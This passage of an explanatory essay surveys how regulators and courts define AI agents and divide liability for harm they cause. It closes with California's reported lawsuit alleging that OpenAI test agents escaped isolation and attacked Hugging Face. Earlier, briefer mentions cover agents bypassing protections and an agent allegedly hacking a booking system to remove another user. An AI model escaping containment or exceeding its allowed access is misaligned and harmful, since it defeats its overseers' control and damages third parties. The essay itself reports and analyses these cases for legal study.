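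The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in the same month. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, the ICO suggests defining agentic AI as a system that combines large language models with other tools and is "likely" to be able to plan, reason, act and learn. The word "likely" leaves it unclear whether a system that never learns would qualify. The ICO describes reports in this series as "early thinking", not guidance or formal expectations. Spain's data protection agency has published technical guidance. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* summarises it as covering AI that plans and carries out tasks autonomously across tools and environments.

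Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The authority accepts that there is no agreed definition, and highlights independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

The AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill from US Senator Mark Warner, would set federal rules for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The bill covers programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools to complete a task, not just to respond to a single prompt.

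| Source | What makes something an agent, or agentic | Tradition it follows | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | perceiving and acting with some autonomy to reach specific goals | the broad feedback loop, limited to AI systems | no, it is a working paper |
| EDPS | coordinating sub-agents, with tools and lasting memory | multi-agent systems and language models | no, it is foresight |
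| NIST | a generative model, plus software that gives it tools and discretion | language models | no, it is a request for advice |
| ICO | a language model joined to tools, probably able to plan and learn | language models | no, it is early thinking |
| Singapore | planning and acting over several steps towards a user's goal | language models | no, it is voluntary |
| AI AGENT Act | using an AI model to plan, act and use tools | language models | only if it becomes law |

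Definitions that name a component are easy to apply but easy to avoid. If a law used NIST's definition to impose duties, a company could avoid those duties by replacing the language model in version (d) with a large reinforcement learner that controlled the same boilers.

### Electronic agents in contract law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The definition does not mention goals, learning or models of the world.

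Suppose a building's oil tank has a level sensor connected to this program:

```
if tank_litres < 200: order(1000)
```

When the program sends an order to an oil supplier, it acts as an electronic agent, and so does the supplier's website if it accepts the order automatically. Under the Act, the two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing, and the building's owner has to pay for the oil. Version (a) is more sophisticated, but the Act does not apply to it because it controls a heater and makes no transactions.

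The low threshold suits the law's purpose. Without such a rule, an owner who regretted an order might argue that there was no contract because nobody was thinking about oil at the time. If the definition required intelligence, people who use simple programs could still make that argument. The official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool, and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. It also says that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts would be expected to interpret the definition accordingly.

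In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes effect only in countries that enact it. It uses the term "automated system" instead of "agent" for a computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene. The parties can agree on whom an automated action binds. Otherwise, the model law attributes the action to the person who uses the system to perform it.

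The model law also covers unexpected actions by automated systems. Suppose a fault makes the supplier's website offer oil at 10 cents a litre instead of $1, and the building's program buys 1,000 litres for $100. The offer still counts as the supplier's, but the buyer cannot rely on it if the supplier could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew or should have known this.

When a program is the buyer, someone has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange let a trader's program sell at about 250 times the market price. Because the program was deterministic, the majority considered what its programmer had known and believed. They found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake and held that the trades were valid.

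That approach works for the one-line oil program, because its programmer chose its only response in advance. It is harder to apply to version (d), because nobody decided beforehand what it should do about an implausible price. The model might write that the price looks like an error and then place the order anyway. Neither the 1999 Act nor the Singapore decision settles whether a court should treat that sentence as the owner's knowledge.

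### Agents who owe duties

In the law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. For example, a caretaker who buys oil for a building's owner is an agent. The caretaker must use reasonable care, follow lawful instructions and be loyal, which rules out taking a secret commission from the supplier. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, concludes that a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and can be neither an agent nor a principal.

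An electronic agent can therefore commit its user to a contract but owes its user nothing. Suppose the owner tells a caretaker to spend no more than $500 on oil, and the caretaker spends $1,000 from the building's account. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a supplier who didn't know about the limit could usually insist on payment if the owner had made the caretaker appear to have full authority. The owner could then claim the loss from the caretaker for disobeying the instruction.

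If version (d) made the same purchase, the supplier might still be able to insist on payment, but the owner could not sue the program. The owner would have to bring any claim against the company that built the system or the one that supplied the model, and neither promised to keep to the $500 limit.

Lawyers are now considering how much to borrow from the law of agency. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a consumer's responsibility for an agent's actions will probably depend on what authority the consumer actually delegated, whether the consumer's setup and use of the agent created apparent authority, and what confirmations the agent's workflow included. The law firm also asks whether someone has really consented to a website's terms if an agent accepted them, and says the law has not settled such questions.

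Developers could make a program act as if it had some of a human agent's duties. Osmond and Jego describe a proposal by Maas and Olasunkanmi for "treaty-following" AI, which would generally obey its principals loyally but refuse to break a treaty. Such a system might behave much like a conscientious human agent, but if it failed, anyone harmed would still need to find a person or company to sue.

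### Whether existing law is enough

Regulators who think existing law covers agents look first to the organisation that uses them for compliance. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached other organisations' systems.

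Under UK data protection law, whoever decides why and how to use personal data bears the main responsibility. Suppose version (d) can read staff diaries to find out when people will be in a room, and it starts using their medical appointments to predict absences. The organisation that runs the building could not defend itself by saying nobody had told the program to do this.

Osmond and Jego would blame whoever gave the program full diaries when a list of room bookings was enough. They reject the ICO's concern that an agent's purposes might be "too wide" because they think its prompt and tools strictly limit what it can do. Restricting the tools is good advice, but a prompt is only text given to the model, and the cases that led to the ICO's enquiries suggest that technical limits can fail too.

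California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The law applies to AI systems whether or not they are agents. It does not make anyone automatically liable, since a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

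A German court also treated an AI system's output as its operator's own. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that in June the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". It rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

Neither approach fully settles how to divide responsibility among several companies. The think tank interface calls this the "many hands" problem in a policy brief, and adds that unpredictable decisions make it hard to prove that anyone could have prevented the harm.

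Suppose version (d) misreads a calendar entry on a frosty night and turns off the heater, and a burst pipe floods the flat below. The neighbour could try to sue the building's owner, the company that built the heating system or the company that trained the model. The owner could reply that it had followed the instructions, and the heating system's builder could say that it could not have foreseen the misreading. The model's developer may be the hardest to hold liable, because it has no contract with the neighbour, may never have heard of the building, and could point out that the builder's prompt may have contributed to the error.

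*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Srinivasan recommends that policymakers act before harm occurs and courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that make agents' actions traceable. If another company's forecasting agent had sent version (d) a forecast of a mild night, records from such a system could show it. They would help the neighbour decide whom to sue, though a court would still need a rule for dividing the loss.

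### Carelessness or strict liability

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies a central dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable precautions (negligence).

American courts sometimes judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose that a rule in the harness to stop the heater being turned off in a frost costs $20 a year to maintain. It cuts the yearly chance of a $10,000 flood from 1% to 0.1%, which is worth

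$$(0.01 - 0.001) \times \$10{,}000 = \$90$$

a year. A builder who leaves out the rule is negligent by this test. A builder who includes it is not, and the neighbour bears the remaining risk, which amounts to $10 a year on average. Under strict liability, the builder bears that risk too.

In this example, a builder who wanted to save money would include the rule under either system. The systems differ in who pays for the remaining accidents and what the neighbour has to prove. In a negligence case, the neighbour needs evidence of what the builder should have done, and reliable estimates of risk may not exist for a program that can take different steps every night. This difficulty favours strict liability, but strict liability might also make the builder pay for harm that someone else could have prevented more easily, such as an owner who gave the program a reckless instruction.

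An AI agent can cause harm while carrying out a harmless request. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. A court applying negligence law would have to decide whether the user or any of the companies involved should have expected this. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) starts from the view that AI decisions, like human ones, are imperfect and will inevitably cause some harm, and asks whether developers and deployers should be liable for it.

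The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. When assessing a defect, a court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive could cover the flooded flat if it was someone's home, but it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as an office.

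The European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. The debate includes harm that agents cause during testing, which is difficult to handle under both product liability law and the AI Act.

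The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. That policy depends on courts being able to hold someone liable, but Stanciuc reports that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that go rogue. Members of Congress are drafting bills.

Interface suggests the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as a model. The Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. A similar rule for heating agents would need to define that level. Under Feng and colleagues' scale, for instance, the builder might be responsible for a level 5 system, which runs alone, and the caretaker for a level 4 system, which needs approval. That would be unfair to a caretaker who had to approve hundreds of settings a day and could not realistically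 check them.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint puts the number of agents at about 700.

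The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and removed safeguards while testing them. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

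OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

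The case does not seem to depend on any definition of "agent". Xinhua reports that the complaint describes AI agents as software that uses AI models and tools to perform tasks with limited human direction, but neither of its legal grounds requires the software to fit that description. The grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state could bring much the same case against a company that let an ordinary computer virus escape from its laboratory.

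The agents' independence still matters as evidence of what OpenAI should have expected. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular attack, since the agents chose their own steps. The attorney general's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On that argument, the state has to show only that OpenAI should have expected agents like these to escape and cause harm, not that it could have predicted each step.
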